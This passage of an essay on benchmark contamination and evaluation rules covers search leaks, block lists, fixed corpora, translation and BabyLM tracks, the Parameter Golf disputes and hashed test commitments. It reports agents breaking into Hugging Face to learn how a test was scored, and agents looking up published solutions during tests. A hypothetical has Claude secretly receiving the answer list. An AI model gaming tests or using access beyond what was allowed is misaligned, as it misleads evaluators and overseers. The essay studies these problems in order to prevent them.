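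Anthropic made a similar check on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 links to the company's account of how the model recognised BrowseComp while taking it, and lists the corrections that followed. In a multi-agent version of the test, an improved detector flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9% and understated what the model could do.

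Anthropic also reran 11 flagged questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model got only five right, although it scored about 82% on the whole benchmark. If the 11 had been typical questions, it would get five or fewer right less than 1% of the time. This is further evidence that leaks can be concentrated among the harder questions.

The fall in accuracy on a rerun understates how much copies of the test helped if some remain online, and overstates it if the block also removes useful pages. An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how large the second error can be. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answers from a fixed collection, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models averaged 6.2% when searching this collection and 26.1% when answering from memory alone, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Removing good sources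 can make a search agent less accurate than it would be with no search at all, so a block list should remove copies of the test and as little else as possible.

### Block lists and date filters

Cutting the network connection, as NIST plans to do in its text contest, stops search-time contamination but also prevents a search benchmark from measuring the skill it is meant to test. Block lists leave the live web available and block only known copies of the test. Publishing the list lets every competitor block the same pages. The Opus 4.6 system card includes the list Anthropic used for HLE.

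No blocklist covers every page that contains test material. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, the agents' scores fell far less than when search was removed altogether, and the researchers suspect that some of the remaining pages also held test material. Blocking whole sites would exclude more copies, but it makes the test less realistic, because people who use search agents for real work want them to read GitHub and Hugging Face.

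Many benchmarks also have safeguards meant to limit copying. Some include a canary string, which is distinctive text that lets model developers find the test and remove it from training data. Others are available only to registered users. Han and colleagues found unprotected copies of HLE and GPQA that other users had uploaded, some with the canary string removed.

Another approach is to restrict the search to pages published before the benchmark. This should exclude copies of it while keeping most legitimate sources. When Han and colleagues tried Perplexity's date filter, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. However, the filter relies on dates supplied with each page, and these can be missing.

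Other search engines' date filters often let through information from after the cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, tested them on questions that ask a model to forecast an event that has already happened. For 41% of the questions, Google's filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. With the leaked pages, a model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 without them (lower is better).

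A rule against using outside data needs technical enforcement, and monitoring to detect when that enforcement fails. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

### A fixed collection of documents

Organisers can also replace the web with a collection of documents that is the same for everyone. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built one for BrowseComp:

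1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that support every clue.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. Of the 1,266 questions, 830 survived this and the previous step.
3. To make the search difficult, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google, and added the results as distractors.

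The result is a collection of 100,195 documents, in which every competitor searches the same text. Organisers can also give every competitor the same search tool, which turns out to matter a great deal:

| Model | Correct with a keyword search tool | Correct with a neural search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

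GPT-5 beats o3 when both use the same search tool, but loses when o3 has the better one. On the live web, each company may use its own search engine, so a ranking can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the search engine. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures when searching came from not finding the evidence.

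Searching the fixed collection is less realistic than searching the web. The collection is much smaller, and in the standard setup agents see only the first 512 tokens of each document they find. GPT-4.1's score with the neural tool rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents. The selection of questions may also favour some models, because a question was more likely to be kept if o3 could find evidence for it, but nobody has reported testing this.

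To test whether the collection's size affected the results, Chen and colleagues added millions of other web pages, for a total of 9.8 million documents. They describe this as ten times the original size, but it is nearly a hundred times. Accuracy with the neural tool fell from 10.4% to 8.3% for one model and to 7.1% for another, though it still outperformed the keyword tool. The researchers concluded that the small collection is adequate, but they tested the larger one with only two weak models, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would have performed.

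Later work has narrowed the gap. *CORE* (2026) uses both the original collection and a newer version of the test based on ClimbMix, a general web collection not built for BrowseComp. ClimbMix has about 553 million documents and is over 5,000 times the size of the original collection, though it is still a frozen sample of the web. The new version keeps a question only if ClimbMix contains evidence for every step of the reasoning.

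A fixed collection also does not prevent models from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that models could answer between about 20% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools when given four attempts at each.

### Questions about recent events

*LiveBrowseComp* was designed to remove this advantage. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, such as a minor sports result or a newly disclosed software flaw. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages contained the same information. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

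Using the same search tools, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. The questions don't seem harder, since human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. The drop therefore suggests that memory had helped the models on BrowseComp, some more than others. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook it.

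The researchers conclude, on weaker evidence, that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict how well a model searches. BrowseComp's rank correlation is 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with *LiveBrowseComp*, but with only 11 models, that difference could easily be chance. *LiveBrowseComp* also has only 335 questions, too few to distinguish its four best models, which scored between 40.0% and 43.2%.

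Questions about recent events equalise what models can recall from training, but only briefly. Newer models will train on reports of the same events, and the benchmark is on Hugging Face, where a search agent may find it. Organisers therefore have to keep writing new questions, and scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. These questions also make the test less like ordinary research, most of which doesn't depend on obscure events from the past three months. An organiser who wants to know how well an agent answers medical questions can't use questions about earthquakes and video games instead.

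### Publishing the search logs

Logging searches doesn't make the test less realistic, because it leaves the live web unchanged. It doesn't equalise data access during the test, but the logs let other people find leaked answers afterwards and correct the scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) published all the logs from 21,730 agent runs. With the help of language models, they found agents that had searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

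NIST also uses language models to review transcripts, because it has too many for people to read. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, NIST found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs, for example by looking up a published solution. NIST calls this a lower bound because reviewers can miss cases.

Developers can check their own agents in the same way. *Agent2World* (2025) describes an agent that writes programs simulating simple environments and can search the web for background. Its developers looked for any ten consecutive words or symbols that appeared in both the retrieved pages and the reference solution, and found none in 50 tasks from two benchmarks. This rules out large-scale copying, but with only 50 tasks, the true share of tasks with a match could be as high as about 6%. A copied solution with different variable names could also pass the check.

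Most commercial agents show users only a summary and a list of sources, so outsiders can't check the full search logs for leaks. Publishing full logs is also risky, because they contain the test questions and often the answers. Han and colleagues, who released their logs, warn that sharing them can spread a benchmark beyond its original source. They suggest that companies unwilling to publish everything release a shortened account of each search. A list of the web addresses an agent opened would reveal many leaks without putting another copy of the questions online.

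## Rules that limit or equalise resources

Resource rules limit or equalise the data, feedback, time or computation that a party may use. Examples include offline containers, caps on submissions and fixed document collections. These rules apply before the test ends, whereas published logs show what a system looked up only afterwards. Smith thought that a valid evaluation might have to limit "some performers". It matters which performers are limited, because two rivals under equal limits may both still have the test text, and limiting an opponent can make a weak system look strong.

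### Open and closed tracks in translation

Organisers who can't give teams equal resources can at least sort the teams into groups. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, divides its general translation task into a constrained and an unconstrained track. Constrained systems compete only against each other, while unconstrained systems compete against all systems in both tracks.

WMT changed its definition of a "constrained" system between 2025 and 2026. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) defines a constrained system as one that uses only publicly available training data and models, has at most 20 billion parameters, and has its parameters released under an open licence. WMT (2025) required open data and models so that any research group could replicate the work. For the latest contest, WMT (2026) dropped the restriction on training data, so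 a constrained team may train on anything, provided it can release the resulting model. The limit of 20 billion parameters remains, and it applies to the total size if a team combines several models. But a team can use larger models during development, for example by training its small model on a large model's translations.

The old rule limited what teams could use to build a system, while the new one limits the size of the finished system and ensures that others can build on it. A team with a private archive of professional translations now has an advantage in the constrained track, and readers can no longer tell from the track's name that such an advantage is possible. The old rule was probably hard to enforce, because few developers of open-weight models disclose everything they trained on.

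Even the old rule didn't make teams equal, because not every team can afford to train on data that everyone can download. Suppose a team wants to train a model with 20 billion parameters on a public collection of a trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²³ in total. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 83,000 hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $210,000, not counting failed attempts.

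WMT reduces this inequality by suggesting open models that teams can start from, including the previous year's best constrained system. In its separate contest on shrinking translation models, WMT (2026) requires every constrained team to start from the same model, Gemma 3 12B. Differences between the results must then come from what the teams did to that model, though a richer team can still try more ways of shrinking it.

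### Counting the words a model reads

BabyLM, a contest in training language models on about as much text as a child encounters, limits the amount of training data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another. Teams may replace the official collection with their own choice of text within the limit. They therefore have equal amounts of data but compete in choosing it as well as in learning from it.

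Limiting the amount of text was not enough. In the first contest, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), repeated passes through the same text generally did not count towards the limit, so teams with more processors could train on their 100 million words as often as they liked. The organisers concluded from the 2024 contest that more computation went with better results. They now also limit the total number of words used to train a model, including repeats, to a billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller, which for most teams means ten passes through the data.

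Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded groups keep an advantage because they can afford more trial runs before the final one. They argue that poorer groups can at least reuse the winning method the following year. They decided against limiting computation, partly because teams would find it harder to measure than a word count and some might not enter. It was also unclear whether the entries use more computation than a child's brain does.

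The 2026 rules let a team use a second, "external" model to write training text for its entry or grade the entry's output. The external model has to come from an approved list, but it may have been trained on trillions of words. Its output counts towards the 100-million-word limit, and the entry may not use its internal calculations or probabilities unless the team also counts everything the external model was trained on. The rule counts 100 million words written by a model trained on most of the web the same as 100 million words of film subtitles, though an entry may learn more from the model's text. The advantage has been small so far. The previous contest had a separate track for such interaction, and none of that track's entries beat the best ordinary ones.

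A word limit also does not keep the test out of the training data. BabyLM publishes most of its tests, many of which ask a model which of two pieces of text is more probable, much as Smith's evaluation does. A team could use part of its word allowance on text that resembles those tests. To guard against this, the organisers keep some tasks hidden until shortly before the deadline, which is the same approach as Smith's private source.

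### Fixing everything except the data

DataComp-LM, a benchmark introduced by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), compares ways of choosing training text. Each team selects documents from the same pool of about 240 trillion tokens of web text, then trains a model of a set size with a set recipe on its selection. The model is scored on 53 tests. Since the model, the recipe and the amount of training are the same for everyone, a higher score must come from the selection or from chance.

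The contest resembles Smith's comparison of rival data suppliers, except that these teams provide training text instead of test text.

Teams that want to add text from outside the pool enter a separate track. Otherwise, a team with a good private collection could win without being better at choosing documents. Some outside information still enters the main track, because teams may use it to build their filters. The best filter that Li and colleagues tried was a small classifier trained to recognise good text, using answers written for chatbots and popular explanations on Reddit as examples. It favoured web pages that resembled those examples but did not add the examples themselves to the training data.

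The pool is also too large for most universities to process, so Li and colleagues offer the contest at several model sizes, from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters. The smaller versions need less compute, but a data selection that works for a small model may not work for a large one.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, describe several other contests that fix one resource and leave the rest open. What a contest fixes determines what its ranking can show:

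| Contest | What the organisers fix | What teams try to improve |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | Number of words read | Scores on language tests |
| DataComp-LM | Model and training recipe | Scores, through the choice of data |
| NanoGPT Slowrun | Training data | Prediction of unseen text |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Quality of prediction to reach | Training time |
| Parameter Golf | Size of the finished program, and training time | Prediction of unseen text |

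### Charging for stored text

None of these rules puts a price on an external store. Information theory offers a way to do so, called a two-part code. Instead of asking only how well a system predicts the test text, the organisers add the length of the system itself:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{program and its data}) + L(\text{test text} \mid \text{program and its data})$$

Both lengths are in bits. The second depends on the system's predictions, because a system that gives a sentence probability *p* can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Better predictions reduce the second length, but anything the system stores to improve them adds to the first.

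Suppose a model can encode a test of 1,000 sentences in 100 bits each, or 100,000 bits altogether. Its developers consider adding a store of 10,000 sentences, 300 of which are in the test. At 100 bits each, the stored sentences take up 1,000,000 bits. When a test sentence is in the store, the program can replace it with a number that gives its position, which takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits instead of 100. Over 300 sentences this saves about 26,000 bits, minus a little under 1,000 to mark which test sentences are in the store, so the million-bit store saves only about 25,000 bits.

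The store doesn't offset its penalty, even though it covers 30% of the test, which would raise a chance-level distinguisher's score from 0.5 to 0.65 in Smith's evaluation. To offset the penalty, the average stored sentence would have to appear in the test about 1.15 times, but here it appears 0.03 times. Common phrases and regular patterns easily appear often enough, but most individual sentences don't. The penalty therefore favours knowledge that applies to many sentences, in line with the distinction Morris and colleagues draw between generalisation and memorisation.

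Developers who know the test text can do better than this, because they needn't store anything useless:

| What the program stores | Cost of the store (bits) | Cost of the test text (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 sentences collected blindly | 1,000,000 | about 75,000 | about 1,075,000 |
| The first 300 test sentences | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
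| All 1,000 test sentences | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Entrants who store the test text gain nothing by it, because every bit they save on the text is added to the size of their store. They can still gain by tuning the program to the text, which takes few bits. Counting storage in the score is therefore a partial substitute for Smith's private source, because it removes the advantage of lookup even when everybody has the test text.

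In the Hutter Prize, which has run since 2006, contestants compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia, now one gigabyte long, that anyone can download beforehand. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. A contestant who hides Wikipedia articles in the program gains nothing, because the program gets longer by at least as much as the file gets shorter. The rules also limit running time and memory, so that nobody wins through computing power alone.

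Counting a large language model's parameters as part of its compressed output can make the result far larger than the original text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the same gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and including it raised the total to about 14,000% of the original size. That total is the right measure for sending one gigabyte to someone who doesn't have the model. It is much less informative about a model that will process millions of times as much text, because the size of the parameters would be negligible by comparison.

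### A size limit and a public test set

Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in March and April 2026, used a limit on size instead of a price. OpenAI's published terms limited each entry to 16 megabytes, including code and parameters, and to ten minutes of training on eight H100 graphics processors. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of a fixed collection of web text, so lower was better. All entrants used the same training text and could also download the test text.

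Within the first three days, Spokane Way (2026) submitted an entry, *Paid Prefix + Train-Only 7L 384d*, that stored part of the test text. It used 8.75 megabytes for a compressed copy of the first 12.9 million test tokens, about a fifth of the total, and 7.12 megabytes for a small model to handle the rest. The entry scored 1.0217, when the record was 1.1748. Spokane Way argued that the rules limited the number of bytes but not their contents, and that the entry had made room for the stored text by using a smaller model.

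That argument had some support in the rules. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a set of answers for contestants, allowed them to use training data during the evaluation if it fitted within the 16 megabytes. It did not extend this permission to test data, but it encouraged "aggressive, creative" evaluation methods.

The published figures are enough to estimate the entry's score under a two-part code. The stored text took up 70 million bits, or 5.4 per token. The model needed about 3.1 bits per token on the remaining text. If the stored tokens were about as hard to predict as the others, the model could have encoded them in 41 million bits, so storing them increased the total by 29 million bits.

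| Entry | Program and data (million bits) | Test text (million bits) | Total (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokane Way's model without the store | 57 | 195 | 252 |
| Spokane Way's model with the store | 127 | 154 | 282 |
| The contest's eventual winner | 128 | 160 | 288 |

Without the stored test text, the model would have scored about 1.29, worse than the 1.2244 of OpenAI's simple starter example. A penalty for each byte would have exposed this, but the rules allowed up to 16 megabytes without penalty, and the stored text lowered the score more than a larger model would have.

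In the discussion below spokane-way's *SOTA Attempt* (2026), an organiser rejected the entry and offered to keep it outside the rankings as an example of what not to do. The organiser granted that the idea would make some sense in a compression contest, where a good model should always beat a stored copy, but in a contest about predicting unseen text it amounted to training on the test set.

The last row of the table shows why OpenAI might still have preferred limiting a model's size to adding it to the total. The winning entry predicted text far better than Spokane Way's small model, yet it has the highest total, assuming that it used all 16 megabytes. The test text is only about 150 million bytes long, too short for better predictions to offset the larger model's size. If its accuracy stayed the same, the winner would overtake the small model on a text of about 300 million bytes. A size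 limit avoids this penalty on larger models, but it requires either a separate rule against storing the test text or a test text that only the organiser has.

### Leaks and rules made along the way

The separate rule failed on the last day of the contest. In *Parameter Golf*, a blog post on the contest, leon2k2k2k reports that many participants had copied a data-preparation script that by default set aside 10,000 documents for testing instead of 50,000. Everyone who used that setting had trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents. The best of these entries scored 1.043, compared with 1.0576 for the best legitimate entry at that point. Its developer had found and fixed the fault eight days earlier, but it returned by accident the same day. The organisers disqualified the affected entries, though most of the developers had not known about the problem.

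Training on 80% of the test lowered the score by only about 1.4%. The size and time limits probably helped keep the effect small, since 16 megabytes can't hold much of a 150-megabyte text and ten minutes leaves little time to memorise it. But the final winner scored 1.0565, only 0.001 better than the previous record, so a 1.4% advantage would have decided the contest.

Other disputes concerned a store that takes up no space in the entry because the program builds it during the test. A program can count which words follow which in the test text it has already processed, and use the counts to predict the rest. This is legitimate if the program fixes each prediction before it reads the next token. One popular version looked at the next token to decide whether to apply its counts. In others, the probabilities of the possible continuations added up to more than 1. Scores fell below 1.0 as a result,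 and leon2k2k2k reports that the most successful of these methods gave no improvement once its probabilities added up correctly.

Participants and organisers settled on four rules while the contest was already under way:

1. The prediction for a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to exactly 1.
3. A system may learn from a piece of test text only after its predictions for that piece have received a score.
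4. Each token receives one score.

The third rule is the most interesting for adversarial evaluation. Smith, too, allowed systems to adapt during the test, and requiring them to answer before they learn lets them do so without seeing the answers beforehand.

Late rules disadvantage people who relied on the earlier ones. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes reaching 0.9642 with such a cache of counts before the organisers retroactively banned the method on 27 March. Invalid methods also spread quickly. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that most participants used coding agents, which sometimes copied ideas from high-scoring entries that had broken the rules. With hundreds of entries arriving on some days, OpenAI built an automatic system to flag suspicious ones for human review.

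These disputes also affect research on the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed 1,430 entries and concluded that blending in word counts was the only technique with a clearly large benefit among strong entries, at 0.08 bits per byte. They excluded 48 entries scoring below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but that threshold would have missed both the documented leak, which produced scores around 1.04, and Maio's banned entry, which scored 0.96. OpenAI had verified only 61 of the scores. The apparent benefit of word counts may therefore come largely from entries that calculated their scores incorrectly.

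### Giving every model the same preparation

A limit on data works only for models that teams train for the contest. Most evaluations test models that already exist, and their developers have prepared them to different degrees for any given task. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice test, even if none of the test questions were among them.

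Evaluators can give every model the same practice on a task before testing, since they can't undo the practice some models have already had. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this with more than 50 open-weight models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 initially scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers trained every model on the same examples of each task, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that most of it came from practice with that kind of question.

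*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Different benchmarks often ranked the same models in different orders, but the rankings agreed much more closely when the models had equal preparation. This is the result one would expect if uneven practice caused much of the earlier disagreement. It doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, since extra training might also erase real differences between models.

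The method corresponds to giving Smith's rival distinguishers the same transparent rounds, and it has similar limits. It equalises practice only if the extra training is long enough for the least prepared model to catch up. It doesn't remove memorised answers, so a model that has seen the test keeps that advantage. Evaluators also need to be able to train the model, which rules out most commercial models. The result shows what a model can do after further training, which is more useful to a developer choosing a model to build on than to someone who will use it as it is.

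### Time and computation

The length of Smith's time limit, *t*, can decide who wins. Suppose a slow distinguisher is right 90% of the time when it finishes, but it misses the deadline in half the rounds and the organisers then guess at random for it. It scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 and loses to a fast rival that is right 75% of the time, though it would win if *t* were long enough.

A time limit also doesn't limit computation, because a team with a thousand processors can do far more in a minute than a team with one. Extra computation helps even without new data. If a distinguisher is right 60% of the time and its guesses about each pair are independent, a majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 guesses and 98% of the time with 101. Repeated guesses by the same model tend to share mistakes, so real gains are smaller, but they can still be large enough to change a ranking.

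The rules of the constrained track in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task limit only the size of the model, not how often a team runs it. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the unconstrained track that ran models many times per passage. A language model produced several candidate translations of each passage, language models compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most wins became the entry. Comparing every pair of ten candidates takes 45 comparisons per passage. On the previous year's test, this method worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

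Parameter Golf limited both time and hardware, so contestants had nearly equal computation for the final run. It allowed ten minutes for training and another ten for evaluation. The evaluation limit mattered because contestants could improve their scores without changing the model. In the original setup, the program cut the test text into blocks and predicted the start of each block with almost no context. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that overlapping the blocks lowered the score by 0.032 (lower is better) but took 16 times as much computation.

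Neither limit covers the experiments that come before the final run. Maio ran out of money partway through and could continue only after receiving free computing credits from the million dollars' worth that OpenAI had arranged for participants. According to the contest's FAQ, there is no clear line between ordinary tuning and unfair use of outside computation. Mintlify gives the example of training thousands of copies with different random starting numbers, called seeds, and submitting only the luckiest.

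The three runs that Spokane Way published give a rough idea of how much someone could gain by choosing the luckiest seed. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.0018. The best of 1,000 such runs would on average beat the typical one by 3.24 standard deviations, or about 0.006, more than five times the winner's final lead. Rerunning the program with the same seed wouldn't expose this, because the result would be much the same. The organisers got better protection by requiring several independent runs and statistical evidence of an improvement.

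Organisers can limit cost instead when systems run on different hardware, which is why Epoch AI's test on unsolved Erdős problems uses a fixed budget. A dollar limit lets each team choose between one run of an expensive model and many runs of a cheap one. However, it depends on prices, which fall quickly and which companies set for their own models. A company that halves its price gets twice as many attempts from the same budget without improving its model. Organisers can avoid choosing a single limit by publishing the score at several levels of spending, so readers can look up the level closest to their own budget.

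### Why a security test should not restrict the attacker

Fairness between the parties, which all these rules seem to improve, is the wrong aim in a security test because real attackers don't follow the organisers' rules. If a company tests a safeguard against attackers who get ten attempts each, and real attackers can make a thousand, the result will overstate how safe the company is.

The error can be very large. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker would succeed about 10% of the time with ten attempts and almost always with a thousand, so a test that stopped at ten would make the safeguard look about 90% effective. Restricting the attacker's knowledge has a similar effect. If Sandhan and colleagues had tried only attacks that need no access to the detector, they would have missed the one that almost always fooled it.

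Equal limits on attackers can cause an evaluation to rank two safeguards in the wrong order. Suppose safeguard X fails at random on 2% of attempts, while safeguard Y always fails on 10% of requests and never on the others. If attackers get one attempt per request, X looks safer, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get any request past X and only 10% of requests past Y.

| Attempts per request | Requests that get past X | Requests that get past Y |
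|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

A contest with one attempt per request would rank X first, although Y is much safer against anyone with patience.

This objection is correct, but a security test can still have limits. Even in cryptography, the adversary doesn't get the private key, since an attack that begins with it shows nothing about the encryption. Similarly, an evaluator should give the attacker everything a real one might obtain, and withhold only what the safeguard's owner can keep secret. If the owner can't be sure of keeping the detector's workings secret, the attacker in the test should have them too.

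An evaluator must also define what counts as a successful attack. The most successful attack by Sandhan and colleagues produced text too garbled for a student to hand in as an essay. Requiring the altered text to remain readable stops the attacker from winning with text that no real attacker would want, though it doesn't restrict the attacker's resources.

Limits on attackers are still useful for comparing attackers. If two corrupters have the same budget and one lowers S further, that one is probably better at that budget. The distinguisher's score from the same contest measures only how well it does against opponents with that budget.

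### Choosing the rule by the claim

Whom to limit therefore depends on what the organisers want to be able to say afterwards.

| Claim | Whom or what to limit | Whom or what to leave free |
|---|---|---|
| A model has learned how language works | The distinguisher and the corrupter, which must have no access to the test text | The data supplier, which needs private text |
| One way of training is better than another | Rival developers, who get the same data, computation and practice | Their choice of method |
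| One selection of training text is better than another | The model and the training recipe | The people who select the text |
| A product is good value | The cost and time per task | The product's use of search, stored data and repeated attempts |
| A detector withstands deliberate evasion | The detector, which its developers must finish before the attack | The corrupter, including its knowledge of the detector and its number of attempts |
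| A detector catches casual misuse | The corrupter, which gets only what casual users have | The detector, including any logs its owner would have in practice |

A contest meant to support more than one of these claims needs more than one score. NIST, for example, could rank detectors against generators with equal resources. It could then let an unrestricted team attack the best detectors, and report the two results separately. The second test would be unfair as a competition, but a school would learn more from it about whether its pupils can get past a detector.

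## Keeping the data supplier honest

If only the supplier holds the test text, everyone else has to trust the supplier. A dishonest supplier can pass items to one competitor, choose items that suit that competitor, enter wrong answers in the key, or replace items after seeing the results.

A data supplier can put one model ahead with small changes to the test. In the earlier example, models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 100 that the other misses. If the supplier drops 50 of the questions that only B got right, calling them faulty, A leads by 84% to 79%. If it instead changes the official answers for 30 such questions, A leads by 80% to 77%, and anyone who later found the errors would probably blame carelessness.

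Some suppliers have a commercial motive to favor certain developers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies running private tests may have business relationships with the developers they test. They also describe how bias can arise without dishonesty. If a company's experts write training data for a model and then judge its answers in a test, the model has already learned what those experts like.

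### When the supplier shares its list

Smith simply assumed that the parties would not collude, although his supplier and distinguisher both gain from a high S.

Suppose John, the supplier, secretly sends Claude his list of 1,000 real sentences. In the diary round, Claude finds the sentence about the late ferry on the list and calls the other one false. It does the same in every round and scores 1.00, although it would have scored 0.70 on skill alone. Claude beats Chloe, who scores 0.75 without the list, and John beats his rival Jennifer, whose data gave S = 0.70 with the same corrupter and an honest Claude. The cheating also makes Zellig's fakes look worthless, however good they are.

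A more careful pair would share only a tenth of the list, which raises Claude's score to 0.73. They could also cheat without John disclosing any items, so nobody would find a leak. They would only have to agree that John will use sentences with an even number of letters. The true sentence about the ferry has 44 letters. Zellig's version, with "early" in place of "late", has 45, so Claude can tell that it is false. If half of Zellig's changes make the count odd, Claude gets those rounds right and relies on its skill in the rest, for a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85.

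Organisers can weaken John's motive by averaging S over many distinguishers. With ten, a partner that goes from 0.70 to 1.00 adds only 0.03 to his result. This doesn't weaken Claude's motive. Smith also expected suppliers to justify how they selected their data. If John has to announce a rule in advance, such as taking the first sentence of every tenth diary entry, he has much less freedom to pick sentences with an even number of letters.

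### Committing to the items

A cryptographic commitment stops a supplier from replacing items after the test begins. It works like this:

1. The supplier puts the items and answers in a file and adds a salt, which is a long random number that it keeps secret for now.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
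3. It publishes the string before the test.
4. The organisers run the test, keep a record of the items they used, and publish the results.
5. The supplier releases the file and the salt. Anyone can now recompute the string and compare the file with the organisers' record.

The salt prevents people from working backwards from the string by guessing. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing hashed answers to questions on dangerous subjects, so that anyone could test a model without learning the right answers. He had to consider attackers who hash many possible answers and look for a match.

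Smith's test is especially vulnerable to this attack because each round has only two candidates. If John published an unsalted hash of each sentence, Claude could hash both candidates and see which one matched. A single hash of the whole 20-sentence list is safer, but if Claude received all 20 pairs at once, it could try all of the about one million combinations in seconds. A secret salt of 32 random bytes would make this search infeasible.

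*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, publishes a commitment to the parameters of its 1,200 hidden test items. Separate hashes fix the wording of the questions and the grading program. Without a fixed grading program, a supplier that can't change the questions could still change how it marks the answers.

A matching hash proves that the supplier did not alter the items, but not that nobody saw them, since John could have emailed the file to Claude an hour before publishing the hash. It also doesn't show that the answer key is correct or the selection fair. A supplier could also publish hashes of five different lists and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. Organisers should therefore accept only one hash per test and void the result if the supplier refuses to reveal the list behind it.

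### Releasing the questions and writing new ones

Step 5 uses up the test, because later models can train on the released answers. The supplier then needs new questions.

First Proof, a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove new mathematical results, went through three batches of ten problems in 2026. The problems come from mathematicians' own research, and their solutions are unpublished. For the first batch, the mathematicians posted encrypted answers online and set 13 February as the date for releasing them (*First Proof*, 2026). The public had a week to work on those problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The organisers then tested four systems themselves on a second batch, which they created and graded between March and June. They released the third on 14 October, after testing five systems.

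In the third batch, each system had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three of the five systems could search the web. The solutions were unpublished, so the organisers didn't need to cut off web access or maintain a block list to stop the systems from looking them up.

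The same paper shows how a test loses value once its answers are available. Its own system, Ansatz, was not among the five. The researchers ran it offline and removed the intended answers from the input, but readers have to trust that these precautions worked.

New research problems are also expensive, so each batch is small. If a system solves seven out of ten, its score has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and combining batches doesn't solve this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the marking scheme changed.

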